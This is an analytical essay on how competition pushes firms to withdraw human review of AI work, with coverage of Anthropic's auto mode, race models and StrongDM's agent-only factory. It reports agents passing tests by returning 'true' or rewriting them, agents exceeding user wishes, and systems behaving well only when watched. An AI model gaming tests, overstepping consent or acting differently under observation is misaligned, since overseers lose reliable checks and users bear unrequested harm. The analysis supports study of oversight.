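Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure by pointing to growth in the computing that researchers use to test ideas. If AI sped up their work, Anthropic would have good reason to buy more of this computing so that researchers did not have to wait for a free machine. Counting that growth separately brings AI's share below half.

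Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a doubling of progress could fit with an eightfold rise in code. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labor and experiments. If these matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate of the labor speedup to ten times. Anthropic employees informally put it at about twelve.

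On this account, much of the delay in AI research comes from experiments rather than people, which reduces the progress lost by waiting for people. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If removing people multiplied research labor by 10.9, as in the first table's last row, but research compute stayed fixed, progress would speed up only 3.7 times. At a machine speedup of 10, the gain from removing people would fall from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. A laboratory would get the full gain if it increased its research compute in the same proportion as its labor. A company with plenty of chips therefore loses more progress by waiting for a slow reviewer than one that is short of them.

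### Whether people are holding the work back

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint about code review, because a bottleneck can slow work without stopping it from speeding up, especially if a company keeps finding ways to widen it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, so the doubling happened with people still involved.

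Outsiders cannot check the finding about bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz's largely alarmed commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. The remaining benchmark evidence cannot replace that analysis, because it comes from tasks in which somebody has already set the goal and the answers are easy to check. It therefore leaves out much of the work a laboratory still needs people to do.

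Anthropic also expressed less doubt to the public than to METR about how close it was to doubling its research pace. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have passed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

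Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how hard the limit presses on different workers. Rearranging the formula gives the price of waiting in terms of the speedup that people already report:

price of waiting = (1 − h) / (1 − hS)

Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR suspects that these answers are too high, and value is not the same as speed. But if a worker's speed has doubled and a tenth of the old job stays human, having AI speed up that tenth as much as the rest would add only about 13 percent to output. At the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's researchers reported, it would add 50 percent, and at eightfold, 350 percent.

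So far, then, the human speed limit probably slows most technical workers only a little. At Anthropic it already slows code review, where finished changes wait for people, though the limit there seems to be loosening. If every line still needed as much human time as in 2024, code output per engineer would have leveled off as it neared the limit, but it grew faster in 2026. Goal-setting seems further from its limit, since one person can direct several agents at once. Still, the backlog of ideas that nobody has time to pursue is an early sign that human time is starting to limit goal-setting too, and the 20 percent result gives Anthropic a reason not to solve this by letting the model choose goals.

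## How competition turns the cost into a reason to remove people

A firm that loses output because its AI waits for human direction might accept that loss for decades if it has no rivals. But if a rival stops waiting and starts to take its customers, the firm has to decide whether to stop waiting too.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first posted in 2016 and revised since, is the best-known version of this argument. It responds to a proposal to keep AI safe by building only tools, which supply information and leave people to act on it, as a map app suggests a route but leaves the driving to a person. Gwern expects agents to displace such tools because agents are both faster and more capable. These two claims rest on different premises and have different implications for human review.

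### Faster agents and more capable agents

The argument about speed starts from the claim that customers want results rather than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and an investor who asks which stock to buy wants the profit. A system that acts therefore delivers more of what people will pay for than one that only advises.

The next premise is Amdahl's law. Gwern imagines a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. While the overseer stays, speeding up the program can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast. As the firm loses more by waiting, it may eventually prefer a machine that is worse than the person in many respects but much quicker.

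Gwern also argues that the person contributes less as the machine improves. The evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess is an unusually favorable case for this argument, because a game ends within hours and nobody disputes who won. In a job without a score, a firm may be unable to tell when its reviewers start doing more harm than good.

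Finally, some people will choose agents whatever others do, and markets and wars will penalize those who don't. Gwern concludes that people will prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse than tools. Gwern also grants that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the change, but expects the pressure to remain. This is a large concession, because it leaves open whether firms will adopt agents even if they are inclined to.

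The claim about capability would hold even if nobody were in a hurry. Gwern reasons that an agent can do whatever a tool does, because it can choose to only answer questions. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It will probably be better, because a system that chooses its own actions can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a component fails. If it tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand tests to get within a degree. If it uses each result to halve the remaining range, it needs ten. Similarly, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, began by predicting moves from human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

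But most of these actions have nothing to do with human review. A system that picks its own test temperatures or training examples acts inside a laboratory or a computer. AlphaGo practiced in a simulation, where a bad move hurt nobody. A company could allow all of this and still require a person's approval before the system pays a bill. The claim about capability supports removing people only where a system has to learn by acting on the world. Gwern gives the example of YouTube's recommendations, which nobody could have approved one at a time. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that took account of how its recommendations changed what users did later. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

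The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the claim about capability. Barak accepts that people will build useful agents and does not argue that a person must always stay in the loop, but sees the issue as one of specialization more than competition. Barak thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a very large model to predict fixed data. Barak estimates that 99.9 percent of the computation for GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, went into such prediction. A light "adapter" then turned the result into a chatbot. An agent could also be a thin layer around a model that only predicts.

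If Barak is right, a firm gives up little intelligence by keeping a person between the model and the world. But that also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, because the model, the expensive part, already exists. One firm's restraint therefore does little to hold back a rival. Since GPT-3.5 came out, developers have also put far more computation into reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own actions. That weakens the case for specialization, but the claim about speed does not depend on that case.

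### Two firms and the private share of harm

A firm would drop a protection that is worth more than it costs only if somebody else bore part of the damage, so speed does not explain the decision.

Suppose two firms sell the same service and each earns $10 million a year. Either firm can speed up its service by removing its human reviewers, which lets it take $4 million a year from its rival. But the mistakes those reviewers would have caught add $10 million a year in expected harm. The firm bears a share *s* of this harm, called the private share of harm, and customers or strangers bear the rest. If *s* is 0.2, the firm loses $2 million and outsiders lose $8 million.

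| | Firm B keeps people | Firm B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps people | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| Firm A removes people | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B keeps its people, A can earn 12 instead of 10 by removing its own. If B removes them, A earns 8 by doing the same and only 6 by keeping its people. A therefore removes its people whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each firm wins as many customers from the other as it loses, so both end up with 8, and outsiders lose 16. This can happen even when both managers are careful and understand the risk. Both firms would do better under an agreement to keep people, but each would gain 2 by breaking it.

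Removing people brings a firm 4 and costs it 10*s*. When *s* is above 0.4, the cost exceeds the gain, so each firm keeps its people. At 0.5, for instance, if one firm alone removed its people, it would earn only 9. Laws, insurers, and customers who leave after a failure can all raise the private share.

So far, removing people has created nothing and has only moved customers around. In practice, faster service has some value of its own, and the rising price of waiting suggests that this value will grow as machines speed up. Let each firm that removes people also create new value *v*, which it keeps. It will now remove them whenever 4 + *v* is greater than 10*s*. With *s* still at 0.2, the results when both firms do so are:

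| New value per firm (*v*) | Change for each firm | Change for outsiders, per firm | Total change, per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −8 | −10 |
| 5 | +3 | −8 | −5 |
| 12 | +10 | −8 | +2 |

When *v* is 5, the firms are pleased with a result that leaves people as a whole worse off. Removal creates more value than it destroys only when *v* is above 10, and even then outsiders gain only if enough of the new value reaches them. If the firms in the last row had to pass on 9 of the 12 in lower prices, each firm would gain 1 and outsiders would gain 1 per firm. Both groups would benefit on average, though the people who enjoy the lower prices may not be the ones the mistakes hurt.

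Making firms pay for all the harm does not fully solve the problem. When *s* is 1, a firm removes its people if *v* is above 6, but removal is worthwhile overall only if *v* is above 10. At a *v* of 8, both firms would remove their people, pay for all the harm and end up with 8 each instead of 10. They would do this because each hopes to take 4 from the other, which adds nothing to the total.

If more reliable machines cut the expected harm from 10 to 3, removing people would be worthwhile overall at any *v* above 3. A race to remove people could therefore be harmful at first and beneficial a few years later.

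### When checking costs more than doing

In the two-firm example, the amount of harm is fixed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a reason why it might grow even if no machine gets worse. Their model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost to verify the result depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × (time until the result shows whether the work was good) / reviewer's experience

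A faulty program may fail within milliseconds, while a bad investment can look fine for years. Experienced reviewers can judge sooner, but they charge more, so using them makes checking more expensive if their higher pay outweighs the time they save.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm automates a task when the machine costs less than a worker. It checks the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay. Tasks that meet both conditions are in the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but cost too much to check are in the "runaway risk zone", and firms automate them anyway.

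For example, suppose a consultant charges $100 for a report on a supplier, and the price of a machine-written report falls from $150 to $5. Having an expert check the machine's report costs $60. Without the check, there is a 2 percent chance of a $10,000 mistake, so the expected harm is $200. If the firm bears a fifth of that harm, the check is worth at most $40 to it.

The firm hires the consultant at $150, but at $5 it uses the machine and skips the check. It could afford the check, since a checked machine-written report would cost $65, well below the consultant's fee. It skips the check because most of the harm would fall on somebody else. If it bore more than 30 percent of the harm, it would pay for the expert.

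Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. In an extension of their model, a firm's verification budget rises with its liability and falls towards the minimum as liability approaches zero. They add that verification has some features of a public good. One firm's verification produces tools and precedents that its rivals can use for free, so every firm does too little of it.

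The volume of unchecked work makes matters worse. In the model, the amount of bad output that slips through equals the amount of machine work, times the share nobody reliably checks, times the share that departs from what people intended. Suppose a company's machines do 1,000 tasks a day, reviewers check 500 of them, and a tenth of all results are bad. About 50 bad results get through. If the machines do 10,000 tasks at the same error rate and the reviewers still check 500, about 950 get through, which is nineteen times as many undetected failures from ten times as much work.

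If the company slowed down until its reviewers caught up, it would lose revenue immediately, while the harm from not waiting may appear much later and partly outside the company. Catalini and colleagues describe the result of not waiting as hidden debt, because the output looks like good work until the failure shows.

They also think that human checking will become scarcer, because firms that automate routine work stop training future reviewers. As early evidence, they cite a study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. As the remaining experts review work, they produce corrections and notes that firms can use to train the experts' replacements.

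The model's weakest point is its central assumption that the cost of checking stays high. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to verify without knowing how the machine reached them. Firms can also have one AI system check another. Catalini and colleagues allow for this but assume that the two systems will tend to share blind spots, so that checking looks cheap while undetected errors pile up. The model doesn't estimate how often that happens, or what either cost is in any real industry. It explains how unchecked work could come to dominate an economy, but not how close any economy is to that point. Early commercial use looks fairly reassuring, since the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, which a customer can check in seconds.

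### Cutting safety to win a race

Competitors may drop precautions even if they would lose everything in a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *μ* and then picks a safety level *q*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Human review would be one such precaution. A team's score is its capability minus *q*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise ends in disaster.

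Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Consider first teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same *q*, and each has a one in *n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *qe* to it, so the expected benefit is *εqe*/*μ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the benefit equals the cost:

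q = μ / (en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a *q* of 0.4 and so accept a 60 percent chance of disaster. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the five teams' risk to 20 percent.

Information makes the race more dangerous in this case. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster, again with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1:

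| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33.3 percent | 66.7 percent |
| Every team's capability | 41.7 percent | 67.2 percent |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. A leader far ahead can be careful, but one only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1.

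More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is that extra teams can make it slightly safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

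The finding about information depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) assume instead that a lead only improves the odds of winning. Public information then makes rivals compete harder if they learn that they are close, and less if they learn that they are far apart. When small leads count for little, the second effect tends to be larger, and public information becomes safer than private information.

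The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival's choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

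The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, they can sustain a slower pace without a contract, because neither wants to lose its business. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 4 percent a year, while keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 2 percent. Both firms are then better off going slowly together if racing adds an effective disaster risk of more than 2 percent a year.

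Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and reacts. Openness therefore helps firms that can respond to each other's moves, but it can be dangerous when a single choice decides the race. However, this kind of restraint protects outsiders only from disasters that would also ruin the firms, not from a steady stream of wrong refunds or bad supplier reports.

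Real competitors may not calculate the way they do in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player by one step. An unsafe move advanced the player by one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. This risk was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

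The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the groups at 60 and 90 percent. Players responded more to the race itself. They were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one, and they tended to take more risks when they were behind. These patterns come from unplanned exploratory analyses, and a company with lawyers and insurers probably weighs its risks more carefully than a player in a short game. Still, the results suggest that raising the private share of harm may do less than the two-firm arithmetic implies once a race is under way.

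### From two firms to a whole economy

Some business writers now recommend what appears as a danger in these models. In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an excerpt from a book for managers, Cheek (2026) argues that companies will fall behind if they insist on human approval for decisions "that a machine could have made yesterday", such as those about prices, supply routes and customers' questions. Stopping to hold a meeting or build consensus about these, he writes, "is not a safety feature; it is a bottleneck". He would keep people for decisions where delegating to AI could do real damage.

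Cheek's main example is automatic emergency braking, which can stop a car before the driver has seen the hazard. This is a good argument for taking people out of emergency braking, which has one narrow purpose and which engineers can test thousands of times before they sell the car. A pricing agent, by contrast, has to balance this month's profit against customers' goodwill, and a bad decision may take a year to show. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, the agent's pricing costs more to verify than the brake does.

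Cheek expects that a company will at first spend more time auditing an agent than it would have spent doing the work, which he calls a "reliability tax". In his view, the winners are the companies that keep going until they can trust the agent to work alone. But a good record during the audits can mislead them. If an agent makes one ruinous mistake in every thousand decisions, there is a 74 percent chance that an audit of 300 decisions will find none. The company would need to audit about 3,000 decisions without finding such a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a thousand.

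Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the result does not depend on managers accepting this kind of advice. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success, and Hendrycks finds all three in AI. Developers build many different systems, they base new ones on those that did well, and some spread much further than others. If systems that need less supervision make more money, they will become more common even if most managers would prefer to keep supervising. Hendrycks also expects selection to favor selfish behavior, such as deceiving people and seeking power.

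How fast this happens depends on how much firms gain by removing people. Suppose firms without reviewers start with 5 percent of a market and grow by 10 percent a year, while the others grow by 5 percent. The firms without reviewers would need about 63 years to reach half the market, which leaves plenty of time to pass a law. If they grew by 50 percent a year instead, they would need a little over eight years.

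Selection also favors whatever the environment rewards, and people control much of what AI systems are rewarded for. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile for thousands of years. Similarly, if buyers abandon AI systems that misbehave, obedient systems will spread. But buyers can select only for behavior they see, so systems that behave well only when checked would spread too. The first step in Hendrycks's argument, that cheap autonomy spreads, is therefore better supported than the second, that selfishness spreads.

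*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over economies and governments even if no AI system misbehaves or seizes power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and states have less reason to care what people want, even though no single decision to replace someone looks dangerous. The losses can also reinforce one another, for instance if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change laws.

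The expected harm of 10 in the two-firm example leaves out this loss of influence. Because the loss does not come from mistakes, more reliable machines would make it larger by speeding up the replacement of people. The private share of the loss is also close to zero, because no court could trace a citizen's lost influence to one company's decision about its reviewers. One objection is that governments compete for retired people's votes even though retired people do little paid work. But they live in countries that still need most other adults to work, and nobody knows how well votes and property rights would hold up if those workers were no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on those protections holding up poorly, and history offers no close precedent that would settle the question.

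### Whether careless firms win

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that uncontrolled AI has a competitive advantage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be good business. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, which is almost the opposite of what Cheek recommends.

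A company can lose a race by being less careful than its rival, as happened with self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leading American robotaxi company. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding its robotaxis. Both companies had taken the driver out of the car, so the case does not show that firms must keep a person in the loop.

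Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets do not always work this way, and that races to the bottom on safety have been common, in steamboats and meatpacking for example, because companies could leave others to pay for accidents. Regulation ended those races by making companies bear more of the cost. This reasoning is the same as in the two-firm example. They disagree with the pessimists mostly about how much of the harm companies already bear and whether governments can raise that share in time.

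Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, at the pace organizations change their habits. Anthropic's shift to mostly AI-written code took about fifteen months. An AI company writing its own software is probably the easiest case, and hospitals will surely take longer. But regulators who are counting on decades may have less time in some industries.

Their view also requires that people notice failures, and connect them to the firm responsible, before that firm has won the market. After a robotaxi crash, this happens within hours. But a hiring agent may wrongly reject good applicants without anyone noticing, because the applicants don't know why they were turned down and the employer never sees the work they would have done. A careless firm could therefore sell such an agent for years without losing a customer.

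The case for removing people also depends on assumptions. Gwern and Cheek are right about a job only if the human step takes up a large part of the time and adds little to the result. That seems plausible for routing parcels and much less so for choosing which drug to develop. The race model applies only when winning matters so much that coming second is nearly as bad as a disaster. Few ordinary markets are like that, since the second-largest firm in an industry is often profitable. The model may better describe how rival armies see each other, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

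## The steps by which human approval is withdrawn

Firms usually withdraw human approval of AI work in stages. At first a person approves every action, and then only those a rule flags. Later an automated reviewer decides and passes exceptions to people. After that, people may check only a sample of what the system has already done. In the end they may look only at overall results, such as the number of complaints.

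A hypothetical coding job shows how much faster each stage makes the work. An agent takes 400 actions at six seconds each, which adds up to 40 minutes if it never has to wait. A person needs 15 seconds to judge an action. Suppose a rule flags 20 actions per job, an automated reviewer refers two to a person, and a person doing spot checks spends ten minutes reading the log of one job in fifty.

| What people review | Time for one job | Human time per job | Jobs one person can cover in six hours |
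|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 140 minutes | 100 minutes | 3.6 |
| Flagged actions | 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 72 |
| Exceptions from an automated reviewer | 40.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 720 |
| A sample afterwards | 40 minutes | 12 seconds on average | 1,800 |
| Total results | 40 minutes | almost none | no practical limit |

Nearly all the time saved on a single job comes from the first change. The later ones save at most five more minutes, but they let one person cover many more jobs, which makes them hard to undo. A firm can change the setting back in a moment, but if its single reviewer covers 72 jobs a day, it would need twenty people to go back to approving every action. At 720 jobs, it would need two hundred.

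Not every firm goes through the stages in this order, or should go through all of them. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields from banking to defense. One worked on driver-assistance systems that are allowed to fail only once in a hundred million hours. Another worked in a government ministry where 94 percent of staff used generative AI daily while officials were still writing the policies on its use. Two of the researchers had earlier proposed five levels of autonomy. After the interviews, the team replaced these with eight dimensions, including how much authority the AI has and how people oversee it, and concluded that a higher level is not inherently better.

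### Fewer requests for approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97 percent. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But there can be hundreds of requests a day, and Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

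Many users have reduced the number of approval requests they get. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. About 5 percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, also allows one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests switched off.

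With such a rule, the user loses the chance to catch an error before it takes effect, and may not realize how much the rule covers. The user also sees less of the agent's ordinary work. The user can easily delete the rule, if they remember writing it. A narrower rule removes much less oversight. Claude Code's newer automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit project files without any check, because reading changes nothing and the project's version history lets the user inspect and undo edits later.

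People also grant more freedom as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of the agent's work between user messages), compared with 5 percent for new users.

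These figures suggest that experienced users move from in the loop to on the loop, which could preserve much of the protection against repeated faults. Experienced users may not intervene more overall, though, because new users can refuse an action they dislike instead of interrupting it. Anthropic sees a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that some people may be changing a default they never liked. People who had bad experiences with the agent may also have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group.

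### A machine that approves

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a second AI model that judges each risky action before it runs. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a research preview and advised people to use it in isolated environments. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and small-team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Users previously decided for themselves whether to give up approving actions, but Anthropic now makes that choice for those on the affected plans unless they opt out.

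Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, and the automated check blocked 89 percent. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the check let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

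The comparison probably makes the machine look somewhat better than it is, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. But Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Since users chose their own mode, the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on.

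The automated check does worse on a smaller and more realistic set of cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and an early version of the check missed 17 percent of them, or about nine. In those misses, it had usually identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attentive user is best placed to catch this kind of error because the user knows what the request meant.

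Anthropic concedes that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. Protection can therefore improve on average while getting worse for some users. But the check adds a safeguard to the quarter of sessions that used to start with no approval. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because frequent approval requests were pushing its engineers to turn off approval entirely.

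People hear about few of the blocked actions. When the check blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. The system goes back to asking the user about every action only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and it stops if nobody is there to ask. In Anthropic's own traffic, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. That would be one or two in a job of 400 actions, so in most jobs the system would never ask a person.

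The gain in speed is harder to measure. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25 percent more pull requests, though the busiest programmers may have been the first to adopt it. The larger change is that nobody has to watch the agent while it works. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight. Its engineers no longer approve each action, but they review the finished code in the morning before merging it.

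Machines are taking over some of that later review as well. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. OpenAI's Codex can hand the final decision on whether to allow a single action to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

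Anthropic's finding about past bugs is good evidence for adding an automated reviewer but weak evidence for removing the human one, because it covers only bugs that the company's existing checks had missed. Suppose those checks stopped 90 of every 100 bugs. The automated reviewer would have caught about three of the ten they missed, but the finding doesn't show how many of the other 90 it would catch alone. To find out, the company would have to run the automated reviewer on changes in which people had found bugs, without showing it their comments. The finding also leaves out false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

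Any user can leave auto mode by pressing two keys, and a company can turn it off for all its staff. But an engineer who has stopped keeping track of the agent's commands will not immediately understand them well enough to judge them when approval requests return. A team that has planned its week around overnight agents would also have to give up some of that work.

### Checking after the fact

Utah has approved a medical program that schedules the withdrawal of human approval in advance. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has issued initial acne prescriptions to adults who have not visited a doctor. Physicians review its work in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

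For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, once a day, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

In the second stage, a physician still reads every case, but only after the prescription has gone out. This saves patients time but saves the company almost no labor, and the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before it is sent. If the patient has not yet used much of the cream, a correction the next day may still prevent most of the harm. Only the third stage reduces the physicians' work, and it leaves most mistakes for patients or pharmacists to notice. The company charges $4.99 a month, so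 it probably could not afford to have physicians read every case forever.

Nolla reports that before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. The first two stages, like any short audit, can reveal common faults but will often miss rare ones. In the third stage, if a physician reads one case in ten, nine out of ten mistakes would be in cases the physician does not read.

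These odds are easier to accept for acne cream than for most medicine. The system cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and can only choose among treatments the company has approved in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. In the terms of the two-firm example, the company cannot lower its private share of harm by contract.

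The agreement makes the withdrawal of human approval unusually easy to reverse, at least on paper. It lasts twelve months, so the state can end the experiment by not renewing it, and any change to the safety plan needs the written consent of all parties. An ordinary firm that drops its reviewers has no such expiry date, so they return only if the firm decides to bring them back. The state's permission may not be enough, however. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state program can waive state rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system needs approval as a medical device.

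### Looking only at results

A team at StrongDM, a security software company, gave up human code review without passing through these stages. Justin McCarthy, the company's technology chief, described its "software factory" in February 2026 in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). Its two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it. McCarthy adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room to improve. The programmer Simon Willison, who had seen a demonstration, compared the arrangement to a "dark factory", a plant with no lights because only robots work there. Willison (2026) took the term from another programmer's scale of AI adoption, where it describes teams in which nobody looks at the code.

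The team first replaced human review with ordinary automated tests. This did not work, because agents could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code, away from the agents. An AI model judges each attempt to carry out a scenario, and the team measures success as the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

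To run enough attempts, the team built working copies of six outside services its software connects to, including Slack and Google Docs. Agents can try thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures too dangerous to cause in the real services. This checks far more behavior than a person could by reading code, and the copies became affordable only because agents could build them.

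StrongDM's *Factory* still reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and for correcting problems in the system as a whole. The team has moved human judgment from the code to the tests, so protection depends on whether somebody has thought of the right scenarios. If nobody writes a scenario about an employee who leaves the company and keeps an old password, the software can score well and still let that person in.

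An average can also hide serious failures. If 99.9 percent of 10,000 attempts satisfy the user, ten do not, and for security software it matters whether those ten load a page slowly or let in an intruder. The scenarios may also become somewhat less useful as they are reused, because each time agents correct the code after failing a scenario, they fit the software more closely to it, much as a student improves on a practice exam by retaking it.

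Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the two rules overturn the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for this. A customer can still sue the company after a failure, but because nobody approved the faulty code, the company would have no approver to ask what they had checked.

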